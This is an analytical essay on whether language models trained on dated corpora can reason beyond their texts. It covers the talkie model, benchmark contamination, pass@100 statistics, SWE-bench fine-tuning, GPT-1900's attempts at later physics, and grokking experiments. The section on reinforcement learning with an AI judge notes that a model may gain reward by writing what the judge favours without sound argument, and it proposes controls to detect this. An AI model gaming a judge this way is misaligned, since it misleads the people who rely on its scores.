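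Any reasoning HellaSwag requires, such as seeing that dough goes into the oven after someone has shaped it, is much the same in both versions. If the score measured only that reasoning, it should have stayed about the same, but it moved by up to 12 points, in opposite directions depending on what the model was trained on. This is probably because models choose the ending whose wording they rate most probable, so a familiar phrase can count for as much as a sensible sequence of events.

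The rewritten scenes are only a little above a paraphrase on the ladder of test questions, yet Qwen3-4B lost almost a fifth of its score on them. This doesn't prove that it had memorized HellaSwag, because someone who reads only modern English would also find a scene harder to follow in the prose of two centuries ago, even if they had never seen the original.

The rewritten version is biased too, but towards the other side. A fair comparison would mean giving both versions to a pair of twins and checking which differences remain when the style changes. Luo and colleagues did not include talkie's web twin, and their two modern models differ from the historical ones in size and design as well as in training text.

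### Turning the test around

Underwood and colleagues did test the modern twin in *Chronologic*. They wrote 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, including diaries, textbooks, trial records and fiction. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and the correct answer comes, with rare exceptions, from a period text. In one version of the test, each model assigns a probability to the correct answer and to between three and seven wrong ones, some factually wrong and others anachronistic in style.

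| Model | Filling a gap in a passage | Writing to a set context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| talkie, post-trained | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |
| talkie's web twin, base | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 10.8% | 8.8% | 38.0% |

In this table, talkie beats its twin in every column, including by 10 points on knowledge and inference, where many of the questions come from old textbooks of subjects such as mathematics, grammar and engineering. In Levine and colleagues' tests, the knowledge gap favoured the modern model. A knowledge score therefore depends partly on whose knowledge the test covers, which a single score for "general ability" can hide. Talkie also scored 19 points lower in the last column after post-training, which supports the caution about instruction training.

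The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is far larger than talkie, yet it fills gaps correctly only 10.8% of the time. Each gap has at most seven wrong answers, so guessing would get at least 12.5%. A score below guessing suggests that the model was drawn towards the wrong answers, most likely because some of them were in modern prose. It did better than talkie's twin on the knowledge and inference questions, which depend less on style.

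The order changes again when models write their own answers instead of ranking given ones, and Underwood and colleagues found that the historical models then can't compete with commercial ones. Having absorbed the prose of the period helps a model rank answers by probability, but to write its own, it must also follow the question and compose something sensible.

A further problem is that some of talkie's lead may be recall. Underwood and colleagues first drew texts at random from Institutional Books, the Harvard collection, and then added others. Levine and colleagues built on the work of the organisation that publishes that collection. Some of the passages that supply the correct answers may therefore be in talkie's training text, which would make the old-text model the contaminated one on this benchmark. Underwood and colleagues did check for memorization by asking models to restore obscure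 names to passages from 16 of the books, and got no correct answers in 240 attempts, but all four models they checked were modern. They suggest that builders of historical models leave specified volumes out of training. A version of talkie trained without the benchmark's 187 texts would show how much of its lead is recall.

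## Learning to program without ever having read code

Python first appeared in 1991, so no genuine page in talkie's corpus contains a line of it. A programming test therefore largely avoids the risk of recall that comes with a benchmark made from old books. The corpus may cover ciphers, remainders and step-by-step calculation. It may even contain Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, which include a table of the operations for one long computation. But nothing in it explains that "def" begins a function, or that "%" can mean the remainder after a division. Programming is also a practical test because a computer can run each answer and check it.

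Writing a working program is on the top rung of the ladder, "new procedure", relative to the old books. No model could produce Python's notation without seeing any, so experimenters put a few Python functions in the prompt. Those functions act as a second, very small corpus. A problem that requires a new procedure relative to the books can therefore require only "new values" relative to the prompt.

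### A hundred attempts at each problem

Levine and colleagues tested a series of model pairs on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem consists of the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and unit tests run the function on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Each pair had one vintage and one web-trained model of the same design, and training computation ranged from roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. The prompts included randomly chosen Python functions as examples, so the vintage models had to learn the language in context. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt passed.

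This measure is pass@100. The more common pass@1 is, as *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese-language models, defines it, the share of problems that a model solves with its first answer. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems. With 100 attempts, rare successes count for a lot:

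| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.3% | 26.0% |
| 1% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% |

The table applies to single problems and can't convert one average score into another. *mini-coder* (Olmedo, 2025) reports both measures for several models on a test of software repair. Qwen 3 4B Instruct, a small modern model, solved 4.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 25.1% in 100. If it had had a 4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 98% in 100 attempts. It must have had a fair chance on some tasks and almost none on most.

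Olmedo reports pass@100 because it measures how many problems a model solves at least once in 100 attempts, and further training can reinforce those correct attempts. For talkie, it reveals an ability even where the pass@1 score might round to zero.

The vintage models did far worse than the web-trained ones. The web-trained models were also weak, since the published chart's scale ends at 25%. Qwen3-8B-Base, a modern model smaller than talkie, solves 76.5% of HumanEval's problems at pass@1, according to *Sharpen Without Search* (2026). The web-trained models probably did poorly partly because FineWeb, the text on which talkie's twin trained, contains little code after filtering. Even a little code in pretraining seems to help a great deal. Some of the web models' lead could also come from recall, as HumanEval's problems and solutions have been online since 2021.

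### One changed sign

Levine and colleagues print one success in full. The problem concerns a rotation cipher, which replaces each letter with the one five places later in the alphabet and goes back to "a" after "z". The prompt contains the complete encoding function, and the model has to write the decoder. The encoder does this to each letter's code number:

new = ((old + 5 − 97) mod 26) + 97

Computers store "a" as 97, and "mod 26" takes the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter "y" is 121, so the sum in the inner brackets is 29, the remainder is 3 and the result is 100, which is "d". talkie's decoder was the same line with a minus sign before the 5. For "d", the inner sum is −2. Python gives the remainder of −2 as 24, so the result is 121, which is "y" again.

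The most modest explanation other than luck is that the model copied the nearest relevant line and changed a plus to a minus because "decode" is the opposite of "encode". Levine and colleagues go a little further, writing that the success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions". It could also have been luck. The line has three plus or minus signs, and only changing the first gives a working decoder. Suppose a model usually copies the encoder unchanged but flips one of the three signs at random in 3% of its attempts. It would then have a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

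The number of correct attempts would help show whether the model succeeded by luck, but Levine and colleagues report only that it succeeded. Thirty correct decoders in 100 attempts would make luck very unlikely, while a single one would fit luck well.

Two further controls would separate the three readings. The first is to keep the encoder but tell the model to write a second function that encodes the text again. If the minus sign appears as often as before, the model is varying the line at random. The second is to use an encoder that changing signs can't undo. Suppose a function adds 5 to a number and doubles the result, so that 3 becomes 16. Reversing each operation but keeping their order gives (x − 5) / 2, which turns 16 into 5.5. The correct inverse, x / 2 − 5, undoes the doubling first and gives 3. A model that merely associates decoding with opposite signs would fail here, while one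 that can work out inverses should sometimes succeed.

Old algebra books teach readers to undo operations in reverse order, so a model that passed the second control would be applying a familiar procedure in an unfamiliar notation, not inventing anything. That counts as "new subject" on the ladder, which would still be impressive for a model that has seen only a handful of Python functions.

A model can also have the right idea and fail the tests because of a detail of the programming language. Talkie's decoder works in Python, where the remainder of −2 after division by 26 is 24. In some languages, such as C, the remainder is −2, and the same decoder would turn "d" into an underscore. Talkie could not have learned from the old books which convention Python follows, and the simplest edit happened to work with that convention.

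### Short programs and slow gains

Every correct solution from the vintage models was either a simple one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small modification of an example program. Even to add two inputs, the model had to learn from the examples how a Python function returns its result. But none of the successes required planning a program with several steps.

Its failures on longer programs are harder to interpret because errors accumulate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting each line right. It would almost certainly solve a one-line problem within 100 attempts, but its chance on a five-line problem would be 1 in 100,000 per attempt, or about 0.1% over 100 attempts. It would look unable to write longer programs even though it was just as accurate on each line.

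The random choice of examples matters too. Levine and colleagues don't specify whether each attempt came with new examples. If it did, and one draw in 50 included a function close to the solution, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 prompts included such a function. The model would then need only a small edit to succeed.

The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with scale. This could reflect a very slight improvement, because pass@100 magnifies small changes. If a model's success rate on a problem rises from one in a thousand attempts to three, its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts rises from about 10% to 26%. Larger models probably also copy more accurately, which would raise their scores even if they understood programming no better. It would be more informative to know whether the longest program the models could write also grew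 with scale.

### How readers took the result

Some readers thought the experiment had settled whether models reason. A user named puzzled on the technology news site Slashdot wrote in *pre-1931 vintage LLM can code Python* that it "puts an end to the thinking that models just memorize". The novelist Sloan (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, arguing that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without trouble and that talkie "can't, not really". Sloan added that the tests so far only scratch the surface and that a larger model might do better. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* stayed closer to the original post, reporting both the limits of the solutions and the gap to modern models.

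Levine and colleagues themselves wrote that there is "a long way to go before this capability is notable". Their result does count against the strongest form of the memorization view, that a model can only reproduce its training text, because talkie's training text contained no Python. But puzzled's conclusion is much broader. A model that copies a line from its prompt and changes one character has written something that wasn't in its pretraining text, but nearly all of it came from the prompt.

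Sloan's comparison with a person is demanding. Someone learning Python would have weeks of practice and a computer that reports errors, whereas talkie had a few examples and could not run its programs. A fairer comparison would give the model something like a course of study.

### Training both twins on software repair

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm describes an experiment of this kind, in which talkie and its web twin trained on the same 100,000 recorded sessions of software repair. In each session, an AI agent works on a fault in a Python project by typing commands to search the files, edit them and run tests. The faults come from SWE-smith, a collection that researchers at Stanford, Princeton and Alibaba built from 128 Python projects. *Training Data for Coding Assistants* describes one of their methods, which is to alter code that passes its tests until it fails. The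 training taught the models to predict what the agent typed, with the files and error messages as context.

The evaluation used 446 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in public software projects. For each task, the model has to change the project's code so that the tests pass. ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder* gives the corresponding results for the web twin.

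| Model | Tasks solved in each run, of 446 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, trained on the sessions | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% | 0.69 points |
| Web twin, trained on the sessions | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% | 1.04 points |

The run counts reproduce the published figures. Across five runs, talkie solved 100 tasks in 2,230 attempts (4.48%), with a standard deviation between runs of 3.08 tasks, or 0.69 percentage points. The "± 0.69" on the model card is therefore the spread between runs. The standard error of the mean is smaller, at about 0.31 points for talkie and about 0.60 for the web twin, which had only three runs.

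The gap between the averages is 1.27 points, or fewer than six tasks, with a standard error of about 0.67. Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two models' scores vary equally, gives t ≈ 1.9 and p ≈ 0.15, meaning that if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 15% of the time. The gap also depends heavily on the web twin's run that solved 31 tasks, since its other two runs only matched talkie's best two.

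The models may still differ. A 95% confidence interval for the web twin's advantage runs from about −0.8 to +3.4 points, and at the upper end the web twin would solve about three-quarters more tasks than talkie. The repeated runs also measure only the variation within one trained version of each model. Retraining each twin on the same sessions might shift the averages, and nobody can estimate the size of that shift from these numbers.

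Still, the web twin's large lead on HumanEval shrank to within the noise once both models had trained on code. The old books may have prepared talkie to learn programming almost as well as the web prepared its twin. Or the sessions may have taught both models nearly everything they used on the test, so that their earlier training hardly mattered.

The sessions contained a lot of code. Olmedo describes a set of 400,000 sessions on SWE-smith tasks, about 5.5 billion tokens, generated by the modern model Qwen 3 Coder with the same agent program. The 100,000 sessions probably come from that set. If they are of typical length, they contain about 1.4 billion tokens. That equals roughly half a percent of talkie's pretraining data, but nearly all of these tokens are Python code, commands and a modern model's reasoning about them. Because talkie was trained on this code, its successes can't show what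 someone could work out from the books of 1930.

Training of this kind can account for most of a modern model's score too. Dettmers (2026) took a model with 8 billion parameters from 0% to 24% on SWE-bench by fine-tuning it. Olmedo trained two small Qwen models on the full set of sessions, and the one with 1.7 billion parameters reached 18.6% on SWE-bench Verified. It had four times as many sessions as the talkie twins but is far smaller, so its lead most likely comes from the code it read in pretraining. Both twins lacked much of that preparation, which may be why their scores were so close.

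Both scores are also near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to show. By September 2026 the strongest model in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5, solved 97.0% of the full benchmark with the same agent program, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models because scores have saturated. The lowest-ranked model in its table, Command A, solved 7.8%, including 14% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes and none of those that would take more than an hour. The twins' 20 or so successes are probably also mostly quick fixes, perhaps no more complicated than the changed sign in the cipher.

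A third model with the same design as the twins, trained on the 100,000 sessions without any pretraining, would help separate the two explanations. If it also solved about 20 tasks, neither the old books nor the web would have contributed much. If it solved none, talkie's score would be evidence that pretraining on books from before 1931 helps a model learn to repair software.

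## Asking models with early cutoffs to reach later discoveries

Researchers can check a model's attempt at a past scientific discovery against the known answer, which the model should not have read if its corpus stops before the discovery. This test requires the model to produce the later idea itself, whereas surprisingness tests such as talkie's measure only how improbable later events are under the model.

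### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. He offered this as a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

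The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. General relativity grew out of the equivalence principle, the idea that nobody can tell gravity from acceleration within a small region. For example, an apple dropped in a lift accelerating through deep space would fall to the floor just as it does on Earth. Einstein published this principle in a review article in 1907, so a complete corpus up to 1911 would contain the theory's founding idea. The model would still have to work out the mathematics, which took Einstein years.

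David Benrimoh, David Harel, Nace Mikus, Peter Stone and Ariel Rosenfeld designed a stricter procedure, also called the Einstein Test. The developers first submit their system's design and training method. An expert committee then chooses a breakthrough the system has not seen and assembles the knowledge that preceded it. The testers present the problems that scientists of the time faced, without drawing attention to facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight. The system may ask for the results of any experiment that was possible then. It passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or supersedes it. The researchers leave open how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

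### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made a much smaller attempt in his project Machina Mirabilis. His model, GPT-1900, has about 3.3 billion parameters and learned from about 22 billion tokens of English text. By the same rough rule used for talkie, pretraining took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, about a fiftieth as many as talkie's.

Hla then trained the model on 2,600 physics books and on question-and-answer pairs written by a modern model. The Hugging Face card for the instruction-tuned version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, lists 32,489 pairs, from which Hla had removed strong opinions and the moral judgments of the period. Finally, Hla used reinforcement learning on physics problems, with a modern model judging the answers. The card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes these problems as observations that conflict with nineteenth-century physics. The training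 method, REINFORCE, makes an answer more likely in proportion to its reward.

The tests cover four topics:

| Topic | The puzzle | The later idea |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbody radiation | Classical physics predicts that a hot body gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths | Matter gives off and absorbs this energy in fixed amounts (Planck, 1900) |
| Photoelectric effect | Whether light frees electrons from a metal depends on its colour, however bright it is | Light itself carries energy in separate portions (Einstein, 1905) |
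| Special relativity | Experiments fail to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light | The speed of light is the same for all observers in steady motion, and time is not (Einstein, 1905) |
| General relativity | Objects dropped in an accelerating lift fall as they do under gravity | Gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent (Einstein, 1907) |

Each prompt describes the observations and lists assumptions for the model to choose from. A prompt on the photoelectric effect might describe how dim violet light frees electrons but bright red light doesn't, then have the model choose whether light spreads its energy evenly or delivers it in portions.

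GPT-1900 mostly failed to reach later discoveries. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, says the model used plausible physical language but showed little grasp of how the phenomena were related. In one of its better answers, on the photoelectric effect, it said that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. Hla is also cautious about his results and treats such answers as glimpses of the right idea from a model too small to reason reliably.

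The failures are weak evidence about models trained on dated corpora in general, because GPT-1900's base model did no better than guessing even on ARC's harder grade-school science questions.

Before these tests, Hla had tried a simpler check based on log-odds, which compare the probabilities a model gives to two statements:

log-odds = log₂(P(modern statement) / P(classical statement))

If the model gives a classical sentence about light a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a modern one 2⁻⁴⁶, the base-2 log-odds of the modern sentence are −6, and the classical sentence is 64 times as likely. GPT-1900 gave higher probability to the classical ideas, as expected of a model trained on nineteenth-century text, which is mildly reassuring about leakage. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because a physicist of 1899 would also have found the classical sentence more natural but might still have given it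 up after seeing the right measurements. The check does suggest that the later, better answers came partly from the further training or the prompts.

### What the judge can teach

A judge that knows modern physics passes some of that knowledge to the model through its rewards. Suppose the model writes 16 answers at each step and the judge marks each one right or wrong. Over 385 steps, the number on the v6 card, the rewards carry up to 6,160 bits. A 60-character sentence amounts to about 122 bits at GPT-1900's average surprisingness for later events, so the rewards could in principle convey such a sentence many times over. The real amount is probably far smaller, since most answers from a weak model are wrong in uninformative ways. But the model may still learn that "separate portions" earns a reward where "continuous" doesn't, and use the phrase without connecting it to the observations.

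The model can also earn rewards by writing in a way the judge favours. A fluent paragraph that mentions a conflict with the wave theory may earn partial credit even if its argument makes no sense. Hla's v6 model reached 0.58 on the physics evaluation, but the card gives no scale, and Hla chose that version because it scored highest. Picking the best of ten equally good versions raises the expected score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise between them. Testing the chosen version on new problems would give a fairer figure.

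One control would be to reward a second copy of the model for a false theory, such as light that slows down as it gets brighter. If that copy learned to argue for the false theory just as readily, the training would be teaching models to match the judge's opinion. Another control would be to hold out a topic. A model rewarded only on blackbody radiation and radioactive decay should still do better on the lift problem if it has learned to reason from conflicting evidence.

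### What the prompt gives away

Much of the work in a discovery is noticing which facts matter and which belief to doubt. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a physicist in 1900 held a thousand background assumptions about light, matter, space and time, and that one was faulty, with each equally likely to be the one. Identifying it would take about 10 bits of information. If a prompt lists four assumptions including the faulty one, only 2 bits remain, so the prompt has supplied the other 8. A model choosing at random from that list would be right a quarter of the time.

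The observations in a prompt can also give away part of the discovery. Philipp Lenard reported only in 1902 that brighter light does not make the electrons it frees move faster. A prompt that includes this fact supplies an experimental result from after the cutoff and hints that it's important. According to 张, Hla also gave GPT-1900 the lift thought experiment, which Einstein had to invent. Benrimoh and his colleagues would count all this as the guiding hand their procedure forbids.

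Two easy tests would measure how much the prompt contributes. The first would give the model the list of assumptions without the observations. If it chose the right assumption about as often as it does with them, the observations played no part. The second would give it the observations without the list and count how often the right idea appears among its wrong ones. The count matters because a model that proposes fifty mechanisms for the photoelectric effect, one of them that light comes in discrete portions, has not done what Einstein did in 1905.

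### Later text in GPT-1900's own chain

The dataset and model cards also give reason to doubt the cutoff. The dataset card, *Pre-1900 Corpus*, describes every document as published before 1900. But *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for a separate, stricter version of the model, warns that the standard base model "includes some post-1900 data". The corpus may have been cleaned after the standard model was trained, or some of its dates may be wrong. The corpus includes newspapers that carry the same risk as the long-running series that leaked into TypewriterLM's corpus, such as the *Vermont Phœnix*, which was published from 1834 to 1955.

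The physics results depend on the standard base. According to the instruction-tuned model's card, the 22-billion-token base was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, and reinforcement learning then produced two versions, v6 and v11. The v6 card lists v11 as the best performer. The best model therefore comes from a base trained on some later text, and it had extra training on physics of the early 1900s. By 1904 Planck had published his proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts, and Hendrik Lorentz had published, in English, the equations that special relativity uses to relate moving observers. Training on text about these would bring a model closer to recall on two of the four topics. Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in portions and his 1907 lift thought experiment should still be missing from the training data, unless the stray later text in the base includes them.

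Measuring surprisingness would not have revealed this. Luo and colleagues found that the same standard base's average surprisingness rose from 1.455 bits per byte on events before 1900 to 2.038 on later ones, almost the same relative rise as talkie's.

Hla's stricter version starts from a base trained only on pre-1900 text and filters its physics books for anachronisms. This addresses the dates of the texts but not post-training, which uses the third version of the instruction data and another round of reinforcement learning. When a modern model phrases thousands of scientific questions, its choice of questions may reveal what is worth asking about light.

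### Would a clean success show reasoning beyond the corpus?

If someone fixed these problems and a larger model still produced the equivalence principle, that would count, by the elimination argument, as reasoning on the top rung of the ladder, provided the prompt had not supplied the idea. The case would be strongest if the model wrote down equations, because a one-sentence idea can be a lucky guess, and a judge who knows the answer will tend to read a vague sentence generously. General relativity's ten linked field equations have to give Newton's law in weak fields and the right orbit for Mercury, so a model would be very unlikely to guess them.

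Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that language models can make such discoveries at all. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) follows the philosopher Charles Peirce in dividing inference into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case and predicts the result. Induction gathers cases and results and infers the rule. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes a case, or a new rule, that would explain it. Zahavy grants that models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but argues that they are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms.

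The argument rests on the accuracy of Newton's theory. Experiments had shown that gravitational and inertial mass agree to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. The unexplained drift was about 43 seconds of arc per century, out of the roughly 540 million that Mercury travels in that time, so the theory was off by less than one part in ten million. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. If anything, it would have been more likely to add Vulcan than to change its account of space and time. Zahavy thinks Einstein got past this by imagining what a falling observer would feel, and that a model would need a simulated physical world to do the same.

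Zahavy concedes that a modern model given Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann came close in 1913, but dropped nearly correct equations because they wrongly believed these failed to reproduce Newton's law. Zahavy suggests that a machine could find such a mistake by testing subsets of the assumptions. His paper lists seven requirements, which have only 128 subsets. A corpus up to 1911 already contains the equivalence principle, so a model could pass Hassabis's test mostly through the kind of derivation Zahavy considers plausible. A test of Zahavy's claim needs a cutoff before 1907 and a prompt that leaves out the lift.

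The best reply to Zahavy is that proposing ideas may be the easy part. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) point to cases where AI made unexpected and fruitful choices, including OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. They write that "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". They think AI lacks judgment about which new idea deserves years of work. Scientists rarely write down how they make that judgment, so there is little text to learn it from.

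Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, offers evidence for each side. He and his colleagues gave a model of orbits many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and it came up with a different, faulty law of gravity for each. The model had plenty of data and still missed the rule, so it failed at induction, before any jump was needed. But Mullainathan also told *Nature*, according to 张, that the Erdős disproof was a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, even though it built on existing mathematics. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so frontier models' proofs of open problems don't refute him directly, but they do make "structurally incapable" look too strong.

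GPT-1900 can't settle this disagreement because the model did neither of the steps at issue. Zahavy emphasizes choosing the phenomenon, which the prompts specified, and Shalyt and colleagues emphasize identifying promising answers, which a judge did.

### Ideas already in the air

Another objection is that a model with a 1900 cutoff has less left to work out than the word "discovery" suggests. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether in 1887, and that Lorentz proposed that objects moving through it shorten by just enough to hide the effect. Poincaré had a time variable that differed between moving observers but called it fictitious. David Hilbert was racing Einstein to the field equations of general relativity in 1915. If several people were close, the text of the period may nearly contain the answer, and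 a model that recombines it would be doing less than Einstein did.

If the history were a reasoning test, I would reply that Lorentz had the right formula but kept the ether. The missing step was to treat the odd time variable as ordinary time, and Lorentz and Poincaré did not take it despite having read everything. A model that took it would have gone beyond its corpus, even if only slightly. The objection therefore weakens success as evidence of genius, but not as evidence of reasoning. It is also a weaker objection for an English-only model, because Planck and Einstein published mainly in German, and a physicist in Berlin had read much that GPT-1900 hadn't.

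### One history, run once

Everyone who builds a test of whether a model can discover relativity already knows the answer. They can adjust the prompts, the judge and the training until the model produces something close to it, and there is no second relativity on which to check the method. Hla's numbered versions are normal engineering, but a success after many versions is weaker evidence.

Using many discoveries helps. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed a set that includes finding the heliocentric model from observations of the night sky, the laws of motion in the video game Minecraft, and the differential equation of a vibrating string from its recorded positions. Benrimoh and his colleagues guard against tuning by having a committee pick the breakthrough after the developers have submitted their system. Neither approach removes the bias in which discoveries we remember,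 since textbooks contain the ones that turned out well and now look natural.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative. An experimenter can make a thousand of them, change one law at a time and keep some back for the final test. However, such a world is usually much simpler than physics in 1900, and its designer has already decided which quantities exist. Shalyt and colleagues add that if models could find simple laws in artificial worlds and rediscover old theories, yet produced nothing comparable in today's physics, the remaining problems might just be too complex or too hard to test.

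### Taking the names out

Training from scratch is expensive, so some researchers hide the answer from a modern model instead. In an early abstract of *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms and asking models to reconstruct the solution. But a model can recognize a discovery from its description as easily as from its name. For example, thousands of web pages describe a person in a sealed box who can't tell whether it is accelerating and then explain general relativity, so a puzzle that uses this story can reveal the answer even without technical terms.

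In their full study, Mishra and colleagues (2025) changed the task by having a model turn the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, into problem statements that left out the solutions. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism. The strongest, GPT-OSS-120B, produced an acceptable solution for 70% to 79% of the problems, according to an AI judge, but matched the published approach at most 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues take this gap as a sign of problem-solving beyond recall.

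That inference is shaky, because a model can recall an answer other than the published one. For one problem, about how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy on graph data, the published paper borrowed ideas from neuroscience. Both models suggested well-known probabilistic methods, which are sensible proposals but also what a model would produce by remembering what people usually do. Mishra and colleagues also concede that some of the papers may have been online before the models' training ended. They avoided this in a smaller study with problems from ICLR 2026. In that study, 20 experts compared solutions on whether they solved the problem, and preferred the models' solutions in 73.5% of decided comparisons. But the experts agreed only weakly, and nobody implemented any of the solutions.

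Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, found a more direct sign that names matter. They used unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and then asked models to reinvent classic algorithms. The models failed on nearly half of them. In a simpler condition, the researchers left the models' knowledge untouched and only blocked them from writing the algorithm's name, and recovery rates still fell by 19% to 39%. A model working from the problem itself should hardly need the name, so it was probably using the name to retrieve the method. Some of the fall could come from the difficulty of avoiding a forbidden word. A control that blocked an equally common but irrelevant term would test this.

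## Models trained only on invented facts and invented arithmetic problems

A model can recall general relativity from a description that doesn't name it. An invented world avoids this problem. If a program makes up 2,000 people and decides at random who mentors whom, a model trained from scratch on the program's output can learn about those people only from that output. This is the tightest seal available, because the experimenter can look up which rung of the ladder each test question is on.

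### Chaining two facts

The most studied task of this kind is two-hop composition. Suppose a model learns that Mira's mentor is Tobin and that Tobin's birthplace is Aldery. It should then be able to name the birthplace of Mira's mentor, without writing anything down in between. Each fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, and the rule is

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t)

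Here h is Mira, b is Tobin, t is Aldery, r₁ is "mentor" and r₂ is "birthplace". Tobin, who is called the bridge, does not appear in the question, so the model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up another.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built a world of 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 relations, each pointing to another entity chosen at random, which makes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 single facts. Every fact ends at an entity with 20 facts of its own, so there are about 40,000 × 20 = 800,000 two-hop combinations, such as the birthplace of a person's mentor. Because the links are random, the first entity in a combination gives no clue to the last, and a blind guess would be right about once in 2,000 attempts.

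Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 40,000 single facts. They left 2,000 of these (5%) out of the chains that combine facts, so the model sees those only on their own. The other 38,000, the familiar facts, also appear in chains.

| Facts in the combination | Approximate number | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 722,000 | Some for training, others for testing |
| One familiar, one held back | 76,000 | None |
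| Both held back | 2,000 | Testing only |

Chained questions test reasoning best when they use facts that never appeared in a chain during training. Suppose Tobin is both Mira's mentor and Ivo's uncle, and training includes questions about the employer of Mira's mentor and the birthplace of Ivo's uncle. A model could store a separate record of Tobin's birthplace for use in chains, then give the birthplace of Mira's mentor without using the plain fact that Tobin was born in Aldery. It has no such record for a fact that never appeared in a chain, so it must apply a procedure it learned on other facts to a fact it learned in isolation.

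### Grokking

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, the standard design for language models, on the single facts and about 274,000 combinations of them, or 7.2 for every familiar fact. After 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training set right, but at most 9.2% of the unseen combinations of familiar facts. Further training on the same data raised the second figure to nearly 100%, after about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training set had taken. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy on combinations of held-back facts was still zero after 2 million steps.

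Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorizes everything stores 40,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations. A model that chains facts stores the 40,000 single facts in its lower layers and a second copy of at most 38,000 of them in its upper layers for the later lookup, about a quarter as much in total. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, which favours the solution that stores less. The pressure works slowly because the memorizing model already gets every training example right. Consistent with this explanation, grokking came sooner with stronger weight decay and with more combinations per fact.

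By the same account, the model fails on held-back combinations because its upper layers hold no copy of the held-back facts, which no training example needed there. When Wang and colleagues examined the model's internal states, they found that it had identified the right bridge even for these combinations, so the later lookup had failed. They then made the lower and upper layers share parameters, so that both lookups used one store of facts. That model learned to answer held-back combinations, though much more slowly than familiar ones.

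The ordinary transformer did better on a different task, comparing two entities by an attribute such as age. It generalized to held-back facts, again through grokking, because it can look up both ages at the same time in the same layers. In a harder version, the training text left out some entities' attribute values and included only comparisons between these entities and familiar ones. The model correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two such entities, where guessing would get a third. It had worked out most of the missing values, which recall can't explain because the corpus never stated them.

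### How much of the failure comes from the data

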